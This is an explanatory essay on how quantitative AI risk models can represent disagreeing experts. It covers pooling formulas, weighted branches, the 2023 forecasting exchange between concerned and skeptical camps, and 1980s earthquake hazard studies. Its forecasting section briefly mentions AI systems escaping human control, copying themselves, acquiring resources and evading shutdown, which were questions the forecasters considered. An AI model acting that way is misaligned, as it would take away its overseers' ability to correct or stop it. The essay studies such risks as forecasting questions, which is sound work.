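# How quantitative AI risk models can represent experts who still disagree

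## The problem and the four ways to handle it

A quantitative AI risk model links the steps from a cause to a harm, assigns each a probability or quantity, and combines them into an overall estimate of risk. Engineers developed this method for nuclear power plants, where it is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). In the first large application, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and used these to calculate the probability of the accident. Researchers are now trying to do something similar for harms from advanced AI, such as cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and loss of human control. Regulators have begun to ask for such models too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk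 Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has no consensus on what it means.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which puts a likelihood and a severity on those steps. They cite a three-step chain from Wisakanto and colleagues that is about as simple as such a model can get:

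P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

Suppose the capability is breaking into the control software of a power grid. If the chance that an AI system can do this is 50%, the chance that someone then misuses it is 20%, and the chance that the misuse causes a blackout is 10%, the model's answer is 1%. (Wisakanto and colleagues work with broad bands of likelihood instead of exact figures, but the multiplication is the same.)

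Finding the three numbers is the hard part. Insurers can model floods using flood records, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Tests of AI systems mostly show whether a capability exists, which helps with the first step and much less with the other two. Modelers therefore turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from experts. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity experts looked at tasks that an AI system could solve, then estimated how likely attackers with such a system would be to complete a given step of an attack. Modelers can use expert judgment at every step of the chain, so disagreement among the experts can affect every step.

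### What the experts disagree about

Experts on AI catastrophe disagree a great deal. In a 2023 exchange between forecasters, months of structured discussion barely narrowed a more than hundredfold gap between their estimates. How a modeler should handle such a gap depends on its cause.

The simplest case is disagreement over the value of one input. Two experts accept the chain above, but one puts the chance of misuse at 50% and the other at 5%. More data may help them agree. For instance, researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI system, measure how much better they do, and compare the result with what the experts assumed.

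Experts can also disagree over the structure of the model. One expert might think that catastrophe requires a human misuser, while another thinks that an AI system could cause it without being asked. For the second expert, the chain lacks an entire path to harm, and changing the value of P(misuse) won't add it. A less visible structural dispute is over whether the steps depend on each other. As Jackson and colleagues point out, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, yet most current models treat such steps as independent. Dropping that assumption takes a lot of work, because a model with ten parameters has forty-five pairs that could be dependent. Experts who differ over structure may not have the same inputs, in which case their estimates can't be averaged.

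The last kind of disagreement is over what counts as evidence, and it can survive full discussion. Suppose two people both start with a 1% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99, and read the same theoretical argument that advanced AI would escape human control. One thinks such an argument is ten times more likely to look this convincing if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by ten, to 10 to 99, or about 9%. The other thinks clever arguments about new technologies look convincing whether or not they are right, so he multiplies his odds by one and stays at 1%. Even if they talk for months and understand each other perfectly, they can still disagree, because they already share the argument and differ only over the multiplier.

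A long record of such arguments, showing how many came true, would help to settle the multiplier, but for AI catastrophe the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Jackson and colleagues describe the same problem for whole risk models: nobody can validate a model without outcomes to test it against, and the model's purpose is to avoid those outcomes.

In practice the three kinds tend to occur together. Someone who distrusts theoretical arguments will probably give lower numbers at several steps, so an expert's answers at different steps tend to be correlated. A camp is a group of experts whose estimates are close to each other and far from another group's.

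### Four options, one small example

Here are invented numbers for a concerned camp and a skeptical camp, both using the three-step chain.

| Step | Concerned camp | Skeptical camp | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Someone misuses it | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| The misuse causes the harm | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| **Result of the chain** | **20%** | **0.1%** | **4.5%** |

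The modeler can *pool the inputs*, which means using a formula to combine the experts' probabilities for each step into one, and then run the model once. With a plain average at each step, the answer is 4.5%, though other formulas can give very different answers. The plain average is an odd compromise, because multiplying the three averages gives the same result as running the model on all eight ways of picking one camp's number at each step and averaging the results. Only two of those eight combinations are views that a camp holds. The other six are hybrids, such as being concerned about capability and misuse but skeptical about harm.

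Alternatively, the modeler can *run one branch per camp*, where a branch is a complete run of the model on one camp's assumptions. This keeps the packages intact and gives two results, 20% and 0.1%. Branches can have different structures, so this option still works where the camps disagree about the chain itself.

After running the branches, the modeler can *combine them with stated weights*. Giving each branch half the weight produces 10%, more than double the pooled answer from the same inputs. If the concerned camp gets only a tenth of the weight, the result falls to 2.1%. Earthquake engineers do this on a large scale with logic trees, which are diagrams of alternative assumptions with a weight on each.

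The weights are hard to choose. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where modelers average several models and give more weight to those that predict better. This works because forecasters can check their predictions against the weather every day. Modelers of AI catastrophe have no such record to check against, so a weight of one half is a judgment like any other input, and it affects the result more than most inputs do.

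The remaining option is to *report both results*, 20% on one camp's assumptions and 0.1% on the other's, without combining them. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts at which support was emerging for using several models instead of one. They mention both averaging the models' outputs and comparing them, and they treat a divergence between models as information about which assumptions matter most. The small example supports this, provided that the reader can see each camp's whole branch. The camps' results differ by a factor of 200, with the capability step contributing a factor of 2 and each of the other steps a factor of 10. Better measurement of AI capabilities would therefore do little to close this gap.

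The options differ in how much information about the disagreement they keep. A pooled model gives a single number with no trace of the split. A weighted combination also gives a single number, but a reader who has the weights and the branch results can recalculate it with different weights. Reporting the two results separately shows the size of the gap, and publishing the full branches also shows its sources. A reader can calculate the 10% from the branches but can't recover the branches from the 10%, because two camps that agreed on 10% would have produced the same figure.

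A modeler can cover several points on this scale in one publication by reporting every input from each camp, both results, the weights and the combined number. The document will be longer, and readers may quote only the combined number.

### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is chance variation in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, illustrates the difference with an example of two dice borrowed from Hofer. Someone keeps throwing the first die, while the second lies under a cover with its number already fixed. The probability of a six on the first die describes how often sixes come up, but the same probability for the second describes only what the observers know. Lifting the cover would end the uncertainty about the second die, but no amount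 of study would end it for the next throw of the first.

Most real questions involve both uncertainty that research can reduce and randomness that it can't. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector that produces false alarms. Research can establish how often they occur, but the timing of the next one remains random.

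A split between AI camps resembles the covered die because at least one camp is badly wrong about how AI systems, their users and their safeguards behave, and people could in principle find out which. The risk does not switch between 20% and 0.1% from one year to the next, so the half-and-half weights in the example are degrees of belief rather than frequencies.

This affects how to read the 10%. Suppose the figure applied separately to each of a hundred similar power grids. If the 10% reflected pure chance, there would be about ten blackouts, give or take a few, because random variation partly cancels out over many cases. If it is instead an even bet between the two camps, there will be around twenty blackouts if one camp is right and most likely none if the other is. Ten would be a surprise, even though it is the average. Abrahamsson makes the general point that ignorance, unlike chance,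 does not cancel out in a risk analysis.

The boundary between the two is less firm than in the dice example. Another National Academies panel, reviewing methods for earthquake hazard, agreed that the classification depends on the model. An analyst can treat earthquakes in the eastern United States as random events scattered over a region, or can model an uncertain number of faults in uncertain places. The two approaches give about the same total uncertainty and average hazard, but much more of the uncertainty counts as epistemic in the model with faults. Averaging the camps' inputs causes a similar shift. The resulting 27.5% chance of misuse looks like a fact about how often people misuse AI, although neither camp believes that figure.

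### Six levels of treating uncertainty

Risk analysts had a framework for these choices well before anyone applied it to AI. In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) distinguished six levels at which analysts can treat uncertainty, and Touzet and colleagues now recommend the higher levels for high-stakes decisions about AI. The table follows Abrahamsson's explanation of the levels. Its risk curves are graphs that show, for each size of loss, the chance of a loss at least that large.

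| Level | What the analyst provides | Use or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The name of the hazard, without figures | Enough for a ban, or where protection is cheap |
| 1 | The worst possible loss, without a probability | Someone can always imagine a worse one |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound: the worst one can reasonably expect | Ranking risks by upper bound may not match ranking them by average |
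| 3 | One best estimate, such as a mean or median | Little indication of how uncertain it is |
| 4 | One risk curve, with chance and ignorance merged | The reader cannot separate the two |
| 5 | A family of risk curves, which keeps chance and ignorance apart | The fullest picture, and the most work |

A modeler who publishes only the pooled 4.5% or the weighted 10% is at level 3. If the model also covered losses of different sizes, the weighted combination would give a single curve, at level 4. At level 5, the model gives a family of curves, and a split between camps becomes visible because the distance between the curves can represent what Touzet and colleagues call "the spread in experts' opinion". The analyst still needs a weight for each camp to draw a mean curve through the family.

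Paté-Cornell did not think every decision needed the top level, since a full treatment can be complex and costly. She discusses when it is justified in part of her paper. Her example of a method other fields could adopt came from earthquake hazard analysis.

### Where the choice changes a decision

Some decisions require a number. In one arrangement that Touzet and colleagues propose, developers model the risk of an AI system and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. If the limit is 5%, the system passes under the pooled model, which puts the risk at 4.5%, and fails under the evenly weighted combination, which puts it at 10%. Lowering the concerned camp's weight below about a quarter would make the system pass under the combination too. The experts' views are the same in every case, so the modeler's choice of method decides whether the system passes.

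Older industries have this problem even when their experts aren't divided into camps. Abrahamsson reports on a European exercise, finished in 2001, in which seven teams analyzed the same ammonia storage facility. Their estimates of how often an accident would kill a hundred people or more ranged over two orders of magnitude, so the plant could look tolerable or wholly unacceptable depending on which analysis one trusted. Dutch authorities dealt with the problem by prescribing the models and many of the default values. This makes results comparable, but it gives the regulator some of the responsibility for the uncertainty and doesn't resolve the underlying disagreement.

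A regulator might also want to be cautious. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. In the example, the regulator would use the concerned camp's 20%, which is possible only if the modeler has kept the branches separate.

Choosing between safeguards can be much easier. Suppose one safeguard halves the chance of misuse, and another that costs the same cuts the chance that misuse leads to harm by four fifths. The concerned camp's risk estimate falls from 20% to 10% with the first safeguard and to 4% with the second. The skeptical camp's estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.05% with the first and to 0.02% with the second. Both camps prefer the second safeguard, so they don't have to settle who is right about the total risk. Jackson and colleagues say this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy.

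Even if the camps agree on a ranking, they may still disagree over whether either safeguard is worth its price, because that depends on the total risk. Abrahamsson adds that rankings are less sensitive to uncertainty only when the alternatives are closely comparable, like two routes for the same road. Comparing road with rail transport of dangerous goods takes more care, since the analyst may estimate the two risks by quite different methods. A disagreement over structure can also overturn the ranking. If one camp expects most of the harm to come from AI systems acting without any misuser, neither safeguard affects that path, and the camp would rather spend the money elsewhere.

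## The 2023 exchange between concerned and skeptical forecasters

Real forecasters have split into camps like the invented ones in the three-step example. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end, the median forecast was 20% in the concerned camp and 0.12% in the skeptical camp.

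The institute had already run a larger tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion there did not materially change the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in forecasting competitions. Some readers blamed the format, since the two sides might not have talked enough or the superforecasters might never have heard the best arguments for concern. The 2023 project tested this explanation with fewer people and much more contact between them.

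### Eleven people on each side

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, often with a moderator, and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. In the project, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that held world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

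The skeptical camp consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the earlier tournament. The concerned camp consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organizers found them first through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search.

Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other camp. On these calls, each had to summarize the other's view. In a final survey, they wrote down the best arguments on both sides. The concerned camp's version of the skeptics' arguments largely matched the skeptics' own, and the skeptics described the concerned camp's arguments about as accurately. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence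 that misunderstanding is not the main cause of the disagreement, though they allow that someone could summarize a view well without understanding it deeply.

| | Concerned camp | Skeptical camp |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 31 | 80 |
| Median forecast at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median forecast at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Mean forecast at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

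The ratio between the two groups' medians fell from 250 to about 170, but not all of the drop was due to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited the political response to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had started to pay attention. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo.

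Other adversarial collaborations also tend to end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and about 41% said it was complicated.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, has a more pessimistic subtitle than the original report, with "the potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration changed to "the limits".

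The organizers chose participants for their disagreement, so the gap between the concerned and skeptical camps doesn't measure how far experts in general disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The organizers also chose to put eleven people in each camp, so the even split gives a modeler no reason to weight the camps equally.

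### The search for a question that would close the gap

The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change an expert's estimate of the risk. Nearly all would have an answer by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant forecast how likely the event in question was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the risk would have to be if it didn't happen.

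The crux that did most to reduce the disagreement between the camps was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of two participants, called Blake and Yael, whose result on this question was the median among all 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

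| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptical) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 31.5% | 15.0% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Risk if the answer is no | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

A yes answer would widen the gap between the two sides, and a no would narrow it. Both sides think a no is more likely, so on balance the researchers expect the gap to shrink by about 5%, to about 21.5 points. Most of that change would come from the concerned side becoming less worried after a no, since the forecast of Blake, the skeptic, would hardly change with either answer.

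Part of the reason is that forecasters at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect a more than 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because that alone would put today's forecast above 0.1%. The participants also gave no forecasts for several cruxes coming true together, which could change their views more than any one of these questions suggests.

The cruxes also differed between the camps. Each camp's most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning other superforecasters for the skeptics and prominent alignment researchers for the concerned. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the concerned median would drop to 6%, while the skeptical median would not change. One skeptic explained that if these researchers don't convince him now, he isn't sure he should follow them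 when they change their minds.

For a modeler, this means that a single test result is unlikely to merge the two branches before 2030.

### What the camps agree on, and what they don't

The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. The participants also forecast a wider set of very bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

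| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptical median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any outcome in the wider set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any outcome in the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The two camps look furthest apart in a model that counts only extinction and permanent collapse by 2100. The skeptics expect much of the same harm, but over centuries. They assign 12% to the period from 2100 to 2200 and 20% to the centuries after that, compared with 3% and 1% for the concerned camp.

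The concerned and skeptical forecasters almost agree about one step that a modeler would probably put near the start of the chain. The median probability that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 was 88% among the concerned and 90% among the skeptics. They disagree about what happens next. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that shapes the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics. Some skeptics argued that the last few percent of tasks would take a very long time, as with self-driving cars, and that an AI without advanced robots would struggle to gain power over the physical world.

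The deeper differences are hard to enter into a model as inputs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the skeptics assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned camp starts from the precedent of the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The camps therefore disagree about which claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. The skeptics also trust theoretical arguments with several steps less than the concerned camp does, because they consider such arguments a poor guide to the future.

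Skeptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while some concerned participants argued that many separate things would have to go right for it to survive. As an illustration, take five steps, each with an invented probability of 60%. If catastrophe requires all five to go wrong, its probability is 0.6^5, or about 8%. If survival requires all five to go right, the chance of survival is about 8% and the risk is about 92%. A modeler who calculates risk by multiplying the probabilities of steps toward disaster has therefore already adopted the skeptics' view, whatever numbers the concerned participants supply.

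### Two formulas for one number

A modeler who still wants a single number can combine the forecasts in two standard ways, the linear pool and the logarithmic pool. Let c be the concerned forecast, s the skeptical one, and w the weight on the concerned camp.

Linear pool: pooled probability = w × c + (1 − w) × s

Logarithmic pool: pooled odds = (odds of c)^w × (odds of s)^(1 − w), where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p)

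The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average, and the logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average. For a yes-or-no event with equal weights, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the odds. The pooled probability is then the pooled odds divided by one plus the pooled odds.

With the final medians and equal weights, the linear pool is (20% + 0.12%) / 2, or about 10.1%. The logarithmic pool uses odds, which are 0.25 for the concerned group and about 0.0012 for the skeptical group. The square root of their product is 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%. The linear result is about six times the logarithmic one, and the 5% limit from the earlier example lies between them.

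Now suppose that the skeptics had said 0.001%, less than a hundredth of their actual figure.

| Weight on the concerned camp | Linear, skeptics at 0.12% | Linear, skeptics at 0.001% | Logarithmic, skeptics at 0.12% | Logarithmic, skeptics at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.20% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 1.7% | 0.16% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 12.8% | 8.3% |

The linear pool hardly changes because, once the skeptical forecast is small, the result is approximately the concerned forecast times its weight. The logarithmic pool falls by a factor of eleven at equal weights and by a factor of more than seventy when the skeptics have 90% of the weight.

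The pooled estimate also depends on how the modeler summarizes each camp. Using the camps' final means instead of their medians raises the linear pool from 10.1% to 12.1% and more than doubles the logarithmic pool, from 1.7% to 3.7%. A few higher forecasts pull the skeptics' mean well above their median, and the logarithmic pool is sensitive to that difference.

### What each formula preserves

The linear pool gives the same probability for an event whether the modeler pools forecasts of the whole event or pools forecasts of its separate parts and adds the results. For example, the participants forecast three kinds of extinction by 2100. The concerned group's medians were 12% for extinction that AI causes intentionally, 3% for extinction that it causes unintentionally, and 0.5% for extinction through human misuse of AI. The skeptical group's medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. If we treat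 each set as one person's forecasts, the totals are 15.5% and 0.06%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 7.8% either way.

The logarithmic pool gives 1.04% from the totals and 0.85% from the parts. The difference is modest here, but it comes entirely from how finely the modeler divides the outcomes. Dividing them further lowers the pooled total unless the experts agree about the relative likelihood of the parts, so someone could make the risk look smaller by listing more ways for it to happen.

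The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, external Bayesianity, which Genest and Zidek define in their 1986 review *Combining Probability Distributions*. Suppose new evidence arrives and all the experts agree on its likelihood under each possible outcome. The modeler can update each expert's forecast by Bayes' rule and then pool the results, or pool first and then update the pooled forecast. A pooling formula is externally Bayesian if both orders always give the same answer.

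Suppose everyone agrees that some new evidence should multiply the odds of catastrophe by ten.

| Order of the steps | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Update each camp, then pool | 36.3% | 14.8% |
| Pool, then update | 52.8% | 14.8% |

The logarithmic result is the same in both rows because the weights add up to one, so multiplying both camps' odds by ten also multiplies the pooled odds by ten. The linear results differ because the modeler has not updated the weights. The concerned camp gave the evidence a higher probability than the skeptics did, so Bayes' rule raises that camp's weight from 50% to 73%. Pooling the updated forecasts with the new weights gives a linear result of 52.8%, the same as pooling first and then updating. A linear pool therefore handles evidence correctly as long as its weights represent the probability that each camp is right and the modeler updates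 them too.

Genest proved in 1984 that, with three or more outcomes, the only way to combine experts' forecasts that is externally Bayesian and stays consistent when events merge is to adopt one expert's forecasts and ignore the rest.

The AI camps' main difficulty is agreeing on the likelihoods. If METR found the dangerous abilities in question, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned median would stay at 25%. Some concerned participants would even take the finding as good news, since it would show that the tests work while there is still time to respond. The guarantee of external Bayesianity doesn't cover evidence that people interpret so differently, which includes much of the evidence the camps are arguing about.

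### The case for geometric pooling, and the objections

Those who favor the logarithmic pool also argue that a forecaster who says 0.001% instead of 0.1% is claiming to know a great deal more. The odds fall by a factor of about 100, as they do between 9% and 0.1%, yet the change barely affects a linear pool. Averaging the logarithms of the odds amounts to averaging the strength of the evidence that each forecaster claims to have. Rosenberg and colleagues also measure the value of a crux on a logarithmic scale, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. They combine Blake's 15.0% and Yael's 31.5% for the METR question using the geometric mean of the odds. This gives 22.2%, which differs little from the plain average of 23.3% because the two forecasts are fairly close together.

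The choice of pooling method matters a lot for the main question, and the argument there depends on tiny probabilities being accurate, which is doubtful. The lowest of the 22 forecasts was 0.0000001% at the start of the project and 0.0001% at the end. If one of the 22 forecasters makes that change, the group's pooled odds rise by 37% under the equally weighted logarithmic pool and barely change under the linear pool. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the others forecast. Few people can tell 0.0000001% from 0.0001% by introspection, and several participants called their own long-range forecasts rough or unreliable.

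The second objection is that the weights can't be read as the probability that each camp is right. If there is an even chance that the concerned camp is right, and the risk is 20% if it is, then the total risk must be at least 10%, not 1.7%. A linear pool would give 1.7% only if the concerned camp had 8% of the weight. If the skeptics' forecast were 0.001%, the equivalent weight would be below 1%. In effect, forecasters gain influence by making more extreme forecasts, without any new reason to think they are right.

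A defender can answer that equal weights in a logarithmic pool express a compromise between two opinions that may both be wrong, not the probability that each camp is right. That is fair, but it makes the resulting 1.7% harder to use in a decision, where it would have to serve as the probability of a loss. The linear pool has the opposite weakness. If a camp with a tenth of the weight is certain of disaster, the pooled risk stays at 10% or more, however good the evidence on the other side.

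Forecasting records can't yet show which formula to use. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence on this kind of forecasting comes from geopolitical questions with horizons of up to two years. A formula that scores well on those questions could do badly on a rare event decades away.

Both formulas also fail to account for independent evidence accumulating. If two forecasters start from a base rate of 1% and each arrives at 10% after seeing different, independent evidence, someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would be at about 55%, but both formulas give 10%. Averaging makes more sense when both forecasters have seen the same evidence, as they mostly had after eight weeks of discussion. Other rules, such as Dempster's and Yager's, combine beliefs without forcing them into one probability for each outcome.

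### Keith's objection to combining at all

David Keith made a more basic objection in *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?*, a 1996 essay on expert judgments about climate change. He argued against combining the judgments of experts who hold different models of how the system works. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct, so it can't be used to weight that view.

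If the organizers of the 2023 exchange had recruited fifteen concerned participants and seven skeptics, weighting by headcount would have raised the linear pool from 10.1% to 13.7%, even though nobody would have learned anything about AI. Track records so far offer little help in choosing weights. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025.

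A policymaker also can't tell from the pooled 10.1% what would lower it, because it combines forecasts based on different causal reasoning. A solution to the alignment problem would cut the concerned camp's median to 2% but leave the skeptical median unchanged. The skeptics' forecasts depend more on whether anyone develops technologies capable of killing everybody. A modeler can trace a policy's effect through each camp's reasoning, but not through an average of the two.

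Keith's argument has less force where experts share a model and disagree only about an input, such as how much an AI system helps a novice hacker, although pooling such inputs inside a model with many steps creates other problems. A practical objection to his argument is that if the analyst refuses to supply a number where a decision needs one, readers may average the experts' estimates themselves, with weights that nobody has stated. Stating weights for complete branches avoids this, but it doesn't answer Keith's question about where the weights should come from.

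The same objection applies within the camps. The participants also considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Six of the eleven concerned participants thought such growth would make catastrophe less likely, mainly because it would suggest that people could control very capable systems. The other five thought it would make catastrophe more likely. The group's median of 20% therefore summarizes the forecasts of people who would draw opposite conclusions from the same event.

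The medians within a camp may be inconsistent with each other. For the wider set of bad outcomes, the skeptical medians were 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% after that. These add up to almost 40%, but the skeptical median for the whole thousand years was 30%. One person's forecasts for separate periods should add up to that person's total, but the medians of eleven people's forecasts need not. A modeler who uses the median for every input in a skeptical branch may therefore end up with a set of assumptions that no skeptic holds. It would be safer to take all the inputs for a branch from one participant, and to run several such branches for each camp.

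## Two earthquake studies for American nuclear plants

In the 1980s, earthquake analysts ran models on one expert's inputs at a time. Two organizations used expert judgment to estimate how often strong shaking would hit nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. They ranked the plants in nearly the same order, and their median estimates were fairly close for most plants, but their mean estimates could differ by orders of magnitude.

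Large earthquakes are rare east of the Rocky Mountains, though one struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, to assess how likely such earthquakes were along the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid the government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) to estimate the hazard at all 69 plant sites east of the Rockies. The NRC also recommended that the industry do an independent study for comparison. A group of utilities hired the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research organization, whose study covered 56 of the sites. Both studies came out in 1989.

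### From expert inputs to a hazard curve

A hazard curve gives, for each level of ground shaking, the annual chance that shaking at a site will exceed that level. Engineers often measure shaking by peak ground acceleration, as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. To calculate the curve, an analyst needs to know how often earthquakes of each magnitude occur around the site, and how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from them. For a level of shaking x:

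annual frequency of shaking above x = sum, over all sources and magnitudes, of (earthquakes per year) × P(shaking above x, given the magnitude and distance)

Suppose one source, 50 kilometers from a plant, produces a magnitude 6 earthquake every 2,000 years on average, and such an earthquake has a 4% chance of shaking the plant at more than 0.2g. These earthquakes then add 1/2,000 × 4%, or 2 in 100,000, to the annual frequency of shaking above 0.2g. The analyst adds the contributions from every source and magnitude, then repeats the sum for other levels of shaking to get the whole curve.

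*Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) describes how LLNL obtained the inputs. Eleven seismicity experts each divided the region into zones on a map and estimated how often earthquakes of each size occurred in every zone. Five ground-motion experts each supplied several models of how shaking depends on magnitude and distance. LLNL paired every seismicity expert with every ground-motion expert and, for each of the 55 pairs, ran a simulation that drew values at random from the experts' ranges. Each expert had answered only one of the two questions, so these pairs kept every expert's view intact, unlike the hybrids in the three-step example.

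The simulation produces many hazard curves, which the analysts can sort by height at each level of shaking. The median curve runs through the middle values and the mean curve through the averages. A fractile curve, such as the 85th percentile, runs through the values below which 85 percent of the weight lies. None of these has to match any expert's own curve, because the middle value, for example, may come from a different expert at each level of shaking.

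EPRI organized its experts differently, as Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues describe in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997).

| | LLNL | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The NRC | A group of utilities |
| Sites | 69 | 56 |
| Seismicity inputs | 11 experts, working individually | Six teams of earth scientists |
| Ground-motion inputs | Five experts, each with several models | A weighted combination of models from EPRI's analysts |
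| How the inputs met | Every seismicity expert with every ground-motion expert | Each team's inputs with the weighted ground-motion models |

EPRI's design gave less influence to one person's extreme view. Team members had to agree on their inputs before the analysts saw them, and nobody outside the analyst group supplied a ground-motion model. This may have removed mistakes or hidden real uncertainty, and comparing the two studies' results can't show which.

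### Similar medians, different means

The two studies ranked the sites in about the same order of hazard, according to a National Research Council panel that reviewed the methods. The medians were also fairly close. The US Department of Energy (DOE) compared them for its *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) and found that at 0.20g they generally differed by less than a factor of two. But at two of the three sites the panel plotted, LLNL's median was well above EPRI's. The studies differed more consistently in the spread and the mean, both of which were much larger in LLNL's results.

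C. Allin Cornell, an engineer who helped found this kind of hazard analysis in the 1960s, explained the pattern in *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard Curves* (1991), a report for DOE. He pointed out that estimates for rare events often range over a factor of 100 or more. The range can look symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, but an average is taken on the ordinary scale, where the high values count for far more than the low ones.

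For example, three equally weighted estimates of 1, 10 and 100 events per million years have a median of 10 and a mean of 37. If the experts' uncertainty grows by the same factor in both directions, so that the lowest estimate falls to 0.1 and the highest rises to 1,000, the median is still 10 but the mean rises ninefold to 337.

If the estimates follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of σ in natural logarithms, the relation is exact:

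mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

| 85th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Mean, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 20 | 65 |

Two studies with the same median would therefore differ almost sevenfold in their means if the 85th percentile were three times the median in one and ten times the median in the other. Cornell also observed that the mean often lies near the 85th percentile in analyses of rare events. Under the formula, this happens when the 85th percentile is about 8.6 times the median.

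LLNL's 1993 results for the Arkansas plant, which Sobel lists in full, show the effect. The table gives the estimated number of times per million years that shaking would exceed each level.

| Peak acceleration | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile | Mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.05g | 78 | 540 | 1,273 | 2,010 | 2.4 |
| About 0.25g | 1.4 | 16.5 | 73 | 114 | 4.4 |
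| About 0.5g | 0.11 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 19.9 | 6.1 |
| About 1g | 0.003 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 10.4 |

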